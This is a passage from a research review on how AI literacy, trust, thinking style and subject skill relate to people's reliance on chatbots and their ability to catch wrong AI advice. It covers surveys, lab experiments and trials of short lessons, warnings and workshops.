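Smaller surveys fit the same pattern, including Hu's study of ChatGPT users in China. ChatGPT isn't officially available there, so the students had to reach it through a virtual private network or an unofficial relay service. The sample excluded anyone whose knowledge had put them off using it altogether. In *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making* (2026), Ashour, Alazmi and colleagues surveyed 1,023 people aged 18 to 35 in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. Trust was 0.28 standard deviations higher for each additional standard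 deviation of AI literacy, with the other factors in the model held equal. Confidence in institutions had a slightly stronger link to trust, at 0.30. People who trusted AI more also said they relied on it more when judging social and public issues (0.41).

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea. The study tested whether AI literacy affects how far explanations help people feel that they understand a system, and found a modest effect (0.19). Its support for a link between literacy and trust is limited because it didn't test whether more literate people trust AI more. Participants also rated a system of their own choice, and people tend to keep using systems they trust.

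The South Korean survey's more useful finding is that people who trusted their chosen system more were also more likely to believe that their trust matched its performance (0.63). Rehman distinguishes this belief from actual calibration. Even User A, who accepts every answer, could sincerely report both high trust and good calibration.

### Does the measure explain the conflict?

Because tests and self-ratings are only weakly related, both sets of results could be true of the same people. Suppose that a self-rating S depends a little on tested knowledge K and much more on confidence with technology C, so that S = 0.3K + 0.95C. Each of the three has a standard deviation of about 1, and knowledge and confidence are unrelated. The correlation r between the self-rating and trust T is then

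r(S,T) = 0.3 × r(K,T) + 0.95 × r(C,T).

If trust correlates at −0.2 with knowledge and at +0.5 with confidence, its correlation with self-rated literacy is −0.06 + 0.475, or about +0.42. A researcher who tested these people's knowledge would conclude that knowledge lowers trust a little, while one who asked them to rate their own literacy would conclude that literacy raises trust a lot.

The numbers are invented, but some evidence suggests that self-ratings do behave this way. The 401 online workers in the study by Tully and colleagues also rated their readiness to adopt new technology. Those who rated themselves readier tended to use AI more (a correlation of 0.17), while those who scored higher on a test of AI literacy tended to use it less. Readiness is not the same as self-rated literacy, but the result shows that a measure of attitude and a test of knowledge can correlate with AI use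 in opposite directions within one sample.

Wan, Wen and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of 25,251 university students in *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy*. The overall correlation between AI literacy and self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at something, was about 0.50, but it depended heavily on how the studies had measured literacy.

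| Measure of AI literacy | Studies | Correlation with self-efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report scales that researchers made or combined themselves | 3 | 0.71 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| Established AI literacy scales | 21 | 0.52 | 0.41 to 0.61 |
| Indirect indicators, such as contact with AI | 11 | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.65 |
| Objective test | 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.19 |

Rating one's own literacy is similar to rating one's own chances of success, so people who think well of themselves will score high on both. An objective test removes much of that overlap, which would explain its much lower correlation, but only one study used such a test. The figure of 0.71 is also doubtful as evidence about scales. The studies with homemade scales have exactly the same correlation and interval as the three studies of creative self-efficacy, so they are probably the same studies. If so, it is unclear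 whether the homemade scales or the focus on creativity produced the high figure. The outcome throughout is self-efficacy rather than trust, so the meta-analysis supports the explanation only by analogy.

The global survey contains a similar hint. Whether someone has had AI training is a more objective measure than how knowledgeable they feel, and it correlated more weakly with other answers. The correlation with experiencing benefits from AI at work was 0.24 for training, 0.42 for self-rated knowledge and 0.41 for self-rated ability. Part of the difference could be because training is a yes-or-no question, which tends to produce lower correlations than a graded scale.

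The two comparisons between countries also look less contradictory when their measures are compared. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, which agrees with Tully and colleagues' finding that people in countries with less AI expertise are more receptive to it. The findings conflict over whether people in those countries are AI literate. In emerging economies, 74% said they could use AI effectively, compared with 51% in advanced economies. The gap was much smaller, at 70% to 61%, on a more factual question about whether social media, facial recognition and virtual assistants use AI. Even that question is a poor test, because the right answer is yes for all three, so anyone who tends to agree with every statement would get full marks.

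However, the way literacy is measured can't be the whole explanation, because people who scored higher on the consumer-panel study's 17-question test wanted AI more for some tasks and less for others. The surveys also measure different outcomes. Someone could easily be willing to rely on ChatGPT for coursework without preferring AI to a human as the author of a funny story. A study could separate these explanations by giving the same people a test and a self-rating, then asking how far they trust one particular system for several kinds of task.

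### Using AI without trusting it

Recent American polls show that many people use AI despite doubts about it. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) reports that 65% of US adults said in May 2026 that they had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Among users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on these models for answers. In October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of respondents viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably. More people used AI weekly than viewed it favorably. In August, Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found high concern about AI alongside regular use, including for questions about health and budgeting.

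*Harris Poll finds AI curiosity outpaces trust* (2026) reports seemingly warmer opinions of AI than the October poll, with 48% of respondents positive and 26% negative. But a quarter were neutral, so much of the difference may come from how the two polls classified people without strong views. A favorable view of AI also covers much more than trust in its answers. For example, someone may dislike AI companies and still believe a chatbot's answer about a recipe.

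In the global survey, people who trusted AI more also tended to use it more often, which national totals like these can't show. The correlation was 0.48, so trust and frequency of use shared only about 23% of their variation, which allows for many exceptions. In that survey, 66% of people used AI at least every few months, and 54% were unsure about trusting it or unwilling to. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have been in both groups.

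### Cause and deserved trust

All of these surveys questioned each person once, so none can show whether literacy, trust or use came first. For example, people who already trust AI may sign up for training because they like AI. Age, income and education could also influence all three. In one survey, the online workers who had used AI tools most scored lowest on AI literacy. If use affected literacy, it would most likely have raised their scores, since using the tools ought to teach people something about them.

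A single survey can be misleading, because people who use AI more tend to trust it more at any one time, yet trust has fallen as use has spread. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 of their countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and asked some of the same questions again two years later. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%. Self-rated knowledge hardly changed, so it can't explain the fall. The two surveys questioned different people, so they can't show whether individuals lost trust as they gained experience.

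These surveys also can't show whether anyone's trust was deserved, because none of them measured how often the AI systems were right. Gillespie and colleagues describe the decline in employees' trust as a "healthy recalibration" after people had encountered errors. That may be correct, but trust would also have declined if employees had given up on a tool that had since improved.

The survey's best-known figure on reliance has the same limitation. Of employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. That includes 24% who said they rarely did so, and the question didn't separate low-stakes tasks, such as writing a lunch invitation, from high-stakes ones, such as preparing accounts. The 56% who said they had made mistakes at work because of AI are stronger evidence, since they did accept some wrong answers. But they could report only the mistakes they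 later noticed. People who are bad at spotting errors would tend to report fewer of them, so the least discerning users could appear to be the most careful.

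## Laboratory tasks: do more literate users spot wrong AI advice?

In the lab, researchers can mix wrong AI advice with right advice and count how often participants accept each kind. If understanding AI helps people catch its mistakes, those with higher AI literacy should accept fewer of the wrong answers and about as many of the right ones. The experiments so far give this idea little support. Being good at the task and enjoying effortful thought seem to help more, though not in every experiment.

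The main experiments on this question measured AI literacy by self-ratings, which are only weakly related to test scores. They also did not try to raise participants' literacy. They can therefore show whether people who consider themselves AI-literate catch more errors, but not whether a course on AI would help anyone do so.

### Catching planted errors

Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026), in *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, showed 14 short pieces of Python code to 432 undergraduates in computing courses at the University of Florida and asked what each piece would output. For each one, a chatbot recommended an answer and gave its reasoning. The researchers had prepared these recommendations; eight were right and six contained a mistake, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Students could also ask follow-up questions, which went to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model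 by 2026.

Students accepted 86% of the wrong recommendations and rejected only 2% of the right ones. Their rate of appropriate reliance was about 62%. A student who accepted every recommendation would have reached 57%, because eight of the 14 were right. The average student's own judgement therefore added less than five percentage points, or about two-thirds of one problem.

Before the task, the 432 students rated four statements about their understanding of AI systems and their limits. These ratings had almost no relation to appropriate reliance (a correlation of 0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.12), so a strong link is very unlikely in this group. But all the students were taking a computing course, and differences in literacy might matter more in a sample that included people who know very little about AI.

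Self-rated literacy looked more useful in an experiment where people could look things up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six obscure multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognize themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins, not Asian elephants). A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six were wrong. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. The researchers measured literacy by asking people how familiar they were with seven items related to AI and chatbots.

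When the chatbot was wrong, each additional standard deviation of literacy multiplied the odds of choosing the right answer by about 1.5. For a typical participant and question, that would raise the chance of a right answer from roughly 15% to 21%. Literacy made no clear difference when the chatbot was right, so participants with higher literacy don't seem to have distrusted all of its advice.

However, people with higher literacy did not clearly agree with the wrong answers less often or check more. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were an estimated 14% or so lower, but the estimate was too imprecise to be very informative. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer still had to pick the right one from the remaining three. People with higher literacy may have been better at that step than at noticing the error.

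Checking was mostly habitual. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those visits did not improve accuracy, probably because the researchers had used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Participants who checked could therefore easily find a website that repeated it. Consulting other AI tools, however, was associated with higher accuracy.

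### Trust and missed errors

Trust was a much stronger predictor than literacy in both experiments. In the Python task, trust in the chatbot correlated at −0.42 with appropriate reliance. Each extra point on the seven-point trust scale was associated with a drop of 3.65 percentage points in appropriate reliance. The drop was steepest between low and moderate trust and flattened at high trust. Appropriate reliance never rose as trust increased, so the data show no ideal middle level of trust.

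These figures make trust look worse than it would with a more accurate chatbot. The researchers had made six of the 14 recommendations wrong, and nearly all students accepted the right ones, so students differed mainly in how many wrong ones they accepted. In the fact-checking experiment, where people rejected right answers more often, each additional standard deviation of trust roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong and multiplied them by 1.7 when it was right. People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were also much more likely to reject its answer, whether or not it was correct. Both results suggest that trust mostly affects how readily people accept answers in general, and has less effect on how well they tell right answers from wrong ones.

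Pitts and colleagues also found that the link between trust and appropriate reliance depended on students' AI literacy and need for cognition. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher appropriate reliance was among students one standard deviation above average on each characteristic than among those one standard deviation below. The figures come from the published regression coefficients.

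| Characteristic | Low trust (one standard deviation below average) | Average trust | High trust (one standard deviation above average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | +3.9 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Need for cognition | +3.0 | +1.1 | −0.9 |

Among students who trusted the chatbot little, those with higher literacy relied on it more appropriately, but this advantage disappeared as trust rose. Appropriate reliance fell as trust rose for nearly everyone, and each standard deviation of trust lowered it by 5.7 points for students with higher literacy, compared with 3.6 points for those with lower literacy. Need for cognition followed the same pattern, with drops of 5.4 points for students higher in it and 3.4 points for those lower in it. Pitts and colleagues suggest that once students trust a system, even the more reflective and knowledgeable ones may stop checking it.

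The advantage was small even at low trust, where it was 3.9 points, or about half a problem out of 14. It may also be due to chance. The researchers tested four characteristics, and the two interactions had p-values of 0.014 and 0.040. A Bonferroni correction, which guards against false positives across several tests, would require a value below 0.0125.

Students answered the trust questions after the task, and a student who has just spotted a missing parenthesis has good reason to trust the chatbot less. Catching errors may therefore have lowered trust, although the results seem to suggest that low trust helped students catch errors. If so, the steeper line for students with higher literacy could mean that their trust depended more on how many errors they had noticed. That would be a sign of better calibration, whereas the researchers' explanation implies that literacy stops helping once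 people trust a system. The fact-checking experiment also measured trust at the end, so it doesn't show whether low trust came before or after catching errors.

### Knowing which answers are right

People who can't check every answer need some sense of which ones are likely to be wrong. The law school admission experiment in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* also measured this sense. Participants used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and had to send at least one prompt per problem. On average, they solved 3.5 more of the 20 problems than an earlier sample of 3,543 people working without AI, a gain about as large as their overestimate of their own scores. (The paper rounds these figures to three and four.) ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 right answers, slightly more than the participants, so they would have done a little better by copying every answer.

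The literacy measure was the Scale for the assessment of non-experts' AI literacy (SNAIL), which has 31 self-rated items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. Participants also rated their confidence after each problem. From these ratings the researchers calculated an index, the chance that a person felt more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it distinguished them perfectly. The average was only 0.62. The next table shows how each part of the scale correlated with overestimation and with this index in the paper's two studies.

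| Part of the literacy scale | Overestimation, Study 1 | Overestimation, Study 2 | Telling right from wrong, Study 1 | Telling right from wrong, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Critical appraisal | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Practical application | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

The weak link between self-rated technical understanding and overestimation appeared again in Study 2. People who rated their understanding highly also had confidence that was slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The second result is more relevant to who spots wrong advice, but it was weaker in Study 1, where it could have been due to chance. Neither study measured how often people accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers.

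Study 2 had 452 participants. It added a promised payment for accurate self-estimates, in case people in Study 1 had not bothered to think about their scores, and a comparison group that worked without AI. Even with the promised payment, people with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 points and people without it by 3.9.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) draws partly on these experiments to argue that AI removes a clue people use to judge their own ability. A novice's essay usually reads like one, which gives the writer some idea of their level, but with AI a novice can produce an essay that looks like an expert's. The argument is plausible for essays, but the comparison group in Study 2 misjudged themselves just as badly without AI. Multiple-choice answers may be a poor test of the theory, since a right answer looks the same whoever chose it.

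The researchers did not give the literacy scale to the group without AI, so the link between technical understanding and overestimation may have nothing to do with using ChatGPT.

### Less trust but more reliance

In another experiment, people who rated themselves as more literate trusted an AI assistant less but followed it more. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city that wanted to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants first decided whether to approve this budget. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. The assistant's tone was either warm or neutral, and for some participants it explained its arguments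 with examples from their work, studies or hobbies.

Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% in each group rejected it after the conversation. Neither warmth nor personalization had a detectable effect on this. The researchers measured AI literacy with the same kind of familiarity ratings as in the fact-checking experiment. People with higher literacy were more likely to reject the budget in the end, after controlling for their first decision, their trust and several other characteristics (standardized coefficient 0.176). They also trusted the assistant's competence less (−0.137).

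This is a clear example of trust and reliance diverging, but it isn't evidence that literate people make more mistakes, because the budget question had no right answer. People who changed their minds may have been responding to good points the assistant made. Yazan and colleagues suggest two untested explanations. People with high self-rated literacy may overrate their ability to judge advice, or they may follow it for practical reasons without thinking highly of the assistant. The researchers also acknowledge that their literacy measure may partly capture confidence.

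Here, people who had less trust in the assistant's competence relied on it less. But among people with the same level of trust, those with higher literacy followed the assistant more. The first finding fits the simple idea that literacy protects people by making them trust AI less and therefore follow it less, but the second counts against it.

### Need for cognition and reasoning ability

The clearest evidence that thinking style matters comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School. It reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

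Participants in the main groups could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give right answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, for one part of a problem.

*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong. Once they opened the chat, they followed right advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which means people barely distinguished right advice from wrong.

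Following the chatbot could be a reasonable policy. Given scores of 71% when its advice was right and 31% when it was wrong, access to it would raise a person's average above the unaided 46% as long as it was right more than about 38% of the time. A real chatbot that did worse than that on such puzzles would be very poor. The threshold is low partly because people found the puzzles hard on their own, and it would be higher for someone who could solve most of them.

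People with more trust in AI accepted more wrong answers. People with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, accepted fewer, perhaps because they were more willing to check the chatbot's reasoning. People with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, also accepted fewer. That ability is close to the skill these puzzles require, so they may have solved the puzzles themselves and seen that the chatbot's answers didn't match.

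This could explain why need for cognition helped in the Wharton experiments but had almost no overall link with appropriate reliance in the Python task (a correlation of 0.04). Anyone who thinks about the bat-and-ball problem for long enough has a fair chance of solving it, but a student who doesn't know how a Python loop works may not find the mistake, however much they enjoy thinking. Pitts and colleagues note that earlier research also found need for cognition more helpful in some tasks than in others. Another difference is that the Python students saw a recommendation whether they wanted one or not, while the Wharton participants could avoid bad advice by not opening the chat.

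The Wharton experiments also show that task conditions can change how often people catch errors. In the second experiment, with 485 participants, a 30-second limit per puzzle lowered accuracy overall, and wrong advice still did harm. In the third, with 450, half the participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the others. They received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped more. The improvement came without any teaching about AI, but these participants still accepted most of the wrong advice.

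### Knowledge of the subject

Self-rated subject knowledge predicted appropriate reliance no better than self-rated AI literacy did, even though people who know a subject well should find it easiest to catch errors in it. In the Python task, appropriate reliance had almost no correlation with how students rated their programming knowledge (−0.04) or their confidence in programming (0.02).

In the fact-checking experiment, participants who felt more familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Each additional standard deviation of familiarity lowered their odds of choosing the right answer by about a third and raised their odds of agreeing with the chatbot's wrong answer by about half. A little knowledge may have made the wrong answers sound right. For example, someone who has read that elephants can recognize themselves in a mirror will find "Asian elephants" a believable answer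 to the question of which animals did so first.

Participants' skill appears more helpful when it is measured by performance. Fluid intelligence helped in the Wharton experiments, and the practice scores in Horowitz and Kahn's older aircraft experiment are weak evidence for the same pattern, though that study did not separate right advice from wrong.

Trained professionals can also be misled by wrong AI advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in short case summaries. Software recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, and wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices worse.

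Subject skill, the ability to work out the answer oneself, seems most likely to be the strongest predictor of catching errors, ahead of thinking style and AI literacy. People with this skill can compare the AI's answer with their own without having to guess how reliable the AI is. Thinking style, measured as need for cognition, comes second because it seems to help mainly when people know enough to benefit from extra thought. Self-rated AI literacy comes last. It was associated with better answers in one experiment, made almost no overall difference in another, and was associated with greater overconfidence in a third.

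This ranking is tentative. Pitts and colleagues measured all three in the same students, but only by questionnaire. A short programming quiz without the chatbot might have revealed a benefit of skill that the self-ratings missed, and a proper test of AI literacy might also be a better predictor than the self-ratings have been. If subject skill does matter most, the same person will be good at catching errors on some topics and bad on others. For example, a programmer who notices a chatbot's faulty loop could still accept its wrong answer about painkillers.

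## Trials that teach people about AI and then test them

To test whether learning about AI changes how people use it, researchers give a lesson to one group but not another, then compare how the two handle a chatbot. If people are assigned to the groups at random, those who already know or like AI should be spread about evenly between them, so a difference in behavior probably comes from the lesson. So far, short lessons have lowered trust more reliably than they have improved people's judgement of individual answers. Hands-on practice has had better results than reading, but the evidence for it comes from a less rigorous trial.

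Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite an experiment that gave some reason to expect lessons to work. Jacobs and colleagues asked clinicians to choose antidepressants. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the software's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as age or clinical experience, so teaching the first group about machine learning might not have changed their choices.

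### A four-minute lesson

Puppart and Aru tested a lesson on 36 students in their last year of high school in Estonia, randomly assigning each student to one of two texts. Nineteen students read a text that explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next piece of text, illustrated its limitations with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave advice on using it well. This took them 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT, which took them under a minute.

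All the students then worked on eight math puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's (GPT-4o) answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. In one puzzle, Tiit believes that his clock is five minutes fast and that the correct time is 12:00. His clock must therefore show 12:05, but ChatGPT's solution started from 11:55. Students who rejected ChatGPT's answer chose another from four options.

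| | Lesson | No lesson | Difference (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7.2 | −27 to +13 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% | +17.7 | +2 to +33 |

The intervals were calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The paper's title claims that the lesson doesn't reduce over-reliance, but the first interval is too wide to support that. The lesson could have cut over-reliance by a quarter of all wrong answers or raised it. Reliably detecting a true difference of seven points would take about 260 students in each group. The evidence that the lesson increased under-reliance is stronger (p = .025), but the size of that effect is also very uncertain.

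The simplest explanation is that reading about ChatGPT's mistakes made students wary of everything it said. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because wary students should also have accepted fewer wrong answers, but the trial was too small to tell. If the lesson had made students more reluctant to accept advice without changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, the signal detection formulas predict that over-reliance would have fallen 21 points, to about 35%. A drop of that size is within the interval.

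The lesson also didn't make students think for longer; with or without it, they took about a minute and a half to decide on each answer. Students who spent longer on the wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but students who spent longer on the right answers tended to reject more of them (0.35). Extra time seems to have been associated with rejecting advice in general.

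Students often couldn't correct the errors they caught. They rejected wrong answers 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. A lesson that doubled the number of errors they noticed might therefore have improved their scores by much less.

It is also unclear what the students learned, because the researchers did not test their knowledge. Those who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not about its limitations, which the text covered at length. They may have already known about those. The researchers also excluded five students who read the lesson in under 30 seconds, so the results describe only students who spent at least that long on it.

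Two earlier trials had more encouraging results. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short text warning people that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. The text may have helped because it told people when the system was likely to fail. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

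In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 US adults role-played a language model in training, while 133 others did a different activity. Afterwards, the role-players rated their own AI literacy higher, by about 0.6 standard deviations. But trust in AI fell in both groups, so the drop can't be attributed to the gain in literacy. It may have happened because both activities discussed the limitations of AI.

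### Warnings and calls for skepticism

If a lesson helps mainly by reminding people that AI makes mistakes, a one-line warning like the ones chatbots have long carried might work as well. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a stronger warning on 131 people in Germany and online. Participants first sorted images without help, either abstract shapes or pictures that might be real or fake. In a later session, they sorted the same images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Before that session, the researchers told some participants to stay skeptical and check each piece of advice, and gave the rest neutral instructions.

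About 80% of the advice was right overall, but accuracy started at 90%, fell in steps to 45% and then improved again. Telling people to be skeptical barely changed what advice they accepted.

| | Told to be skeptical | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 44.2% | 46.0% |

These figures count every decision that matched the advice, including decisions people would have made without it. Comparing each person's performance with and without advice makes the instruction look slightly worse. Skeptical participants gained less from right advice than others did, and there was no clear evidence that wrong advice harmed them less. Only one of the four experiments showed a benefit.

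Participants' trust fell as the advice got worse. In a summary by TRR 318, the research center behind the project, Peters says that trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved. Yet participants performed about as well with the improved advice as they had before it got worse. A researcher who had measured only trust would have concluded that the period of bad advice had changed how people used the system.

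The usual chatbot disclaimer did no better in a trial with medical students. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% of the time without it.

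The students rarely followed the advice even without a warning, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise, since the published interval is compatible with a rate between roughly 8% and 32% with the warning. Because neither diagnosis was clearly right, the trial could show whether a warning makes people less willing to change their minds, but not whether it helps them spot bad advice.

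Warnings sometimes work, but nobody has yet established under what conditions. Timing may matter. Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction once, before the task, and they cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which a disclaimer that stayed in view did reduce over-reliance. Puppart and Aru report that the disclaimer also reduced under-reliance.

More detailed warnings can lower trust without helping people decide what to do. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using language models for health information reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and messages specifically about health reduced it further. People who scored higher on an AI literacy test became more confident in their decisions about when to rely on AI, while those who scored lower lost more trust without becoming more confident.

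One reading is that a warning mainly helps people who already know enough to act on it. For example, someone who knows that language models invent references can respond to a warning about false health information by checking the references, while someone who doesn't know that may just feel uneasy. But the study measured confidence, and people who feel more confident about when to rely on AI may still rely on it at the wrong times.

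### Lessons about which questions to ask

A lesson can teach people which questions to ask a chatbot, rather than how to judge its answers. Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested this with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had no university education (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, 2025). The researchers developed the lessons with members of the public and randomly assigned participants to see an animation, images with the same messages, or neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT for help in seven situations, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

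| Situation | Animation | Images | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lower risk* | | | |
| Learning about a health condition | 4.23 | 4.11 | 4.06 |
| Learning about treatment for a condition | 3.94 | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| Finding out what a blood test measures | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Simplifying reliable information | 3.63 | 3.53 | 3.60 |
| *Higher risk* | | | |
| Getting advice about a specific treatment | 2.24 | 2.50 | 2.98 |
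| Interpreting a blood test result | 2.62 | 2.80 | 3.26 |
| Deciding whether symptoms call for a doctor | 2.39 | 2.76 | 3.13 |

The lessons made people less willing to ask the riskier questions but no less willing to ask the safer ones. The animation reduced willingness to ask the riskier questions by an average of 0.70 points, or about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a short cartoon. Both lessons also raised scores on a five-question quiz about ChatGPT, from 3.1 without a lesson to 3.7 with the images and 4.1 with the animation. Trust, rated on a five-point scale, fell from 3.17 without a lesson to 2.84 with the images and 2.58 with the animation.

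After the animation, people trusted ChatGPT less overall and were less willing to use it for riskier questions, but they stayed just as willing to use it for safer ones. General suspicion would have lowered their willingness for both. The man with the headache has a riskier question, so he would be less inclined to ask a chatbot after watching the animation.

But these ratings measure intentions, which people often don't carry out. Participants had also just been taught which kinds of question were risky, so the ratings partly reflect whether they remembered the message and were willing to repeat it.

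Asking ChatGPT fewer risky questions helps if people ask a pharmacist instead, but not if they go without advice or find an answer elsewhere that is no better. The lessons were based on what ChatGPT could do between late 2023 and mid-2024. Advice about which questions are safe needs updating as the systems improve, and Ayre and colleagues note that ChatGPT has since gained the ability to draw on real sources.

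A more ambitious idea is to teach people the specific patterns in a language model's errors. A computer program sorts the model's past answers into groups, looks for groups with many errors and describes them to users, who then learn to avoid the model for those kinds of questions. When researchers tried this, it didn't help. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) investigated why and found that, in the data used, the models did have failure patterns to teach. The training may have failed because the automatic methods described those patterns inaccurately.

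A pattern is worth teaching only if it covers enough cases and a high enough share of them are errors. The invented references in the earlier example would qualify, because a user who rejected the 12 answers that cited a study avoided 8 errors and lost 4 right answers. If only 3 of the 12 were wrong, the pattern would be nearly useless, because the user would lose 9 right answers to avoid 3 errors. As systems improve, patterns as strong as the invented references should become rarer.

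### Practice with a chatbot

For *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) built a two-hour workshop largely around practice, because reading that a chatbot can be wrong gives people no experience of dealing with a poor answer. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong or incomplete. Students then discussed faulty answers together and worked in small groups with a chatbot. They predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and changed the prompt or asked more questions when needed.

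Two days later, the students had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. The problems had not come up in the workshop, and each came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out something important, so that the chatbot would probably give a vague or incomplete answer. The students didn't know that any prompts were incomplete. The final analysis covered 116 students aged about 13 to 15 at one French school.

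| | Workshop (76 students) | No workshop (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The most impressive result is that students who had started with a weak prompt were about twice as likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question if they had attended the workshop. Workshop students' judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been good. Students who had not attended scored about four points lower on problems where they replaced a good prompt with their own than on problems where they kept it. Workshop students did no worse when they replaced a good prompt.

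It is hard to say how much of this is due to the workshop. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable and did not measure students' science ability beforehand, so one class may have been stronger or had a better science teacher. The main analyses account for each student solving several problems, but not for the tendency of classmates to resemble each other, so the p-values are probably too small.

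Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were mostly weaker or less interested students, their absence raised the workshop group's mean score. They would have needed to average about 7.2 out of 20 to bring that mean down to the other group's. That is more than a standard deviation below the mean of the workshop students who took the test, so absence alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The gain in scores is also small. The researchers' test gives a p-value of .040, but the 95% interval for the difference in means runs from about −0.2 to +2.4 points.

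The students also learned to get better answers from a chatbot, which is a different skill from spotting wrong ones. A student who asks for more detail after a vague answer may get a detailed answer that is false. The workshop did not measure whether students checked answers against outside sources.

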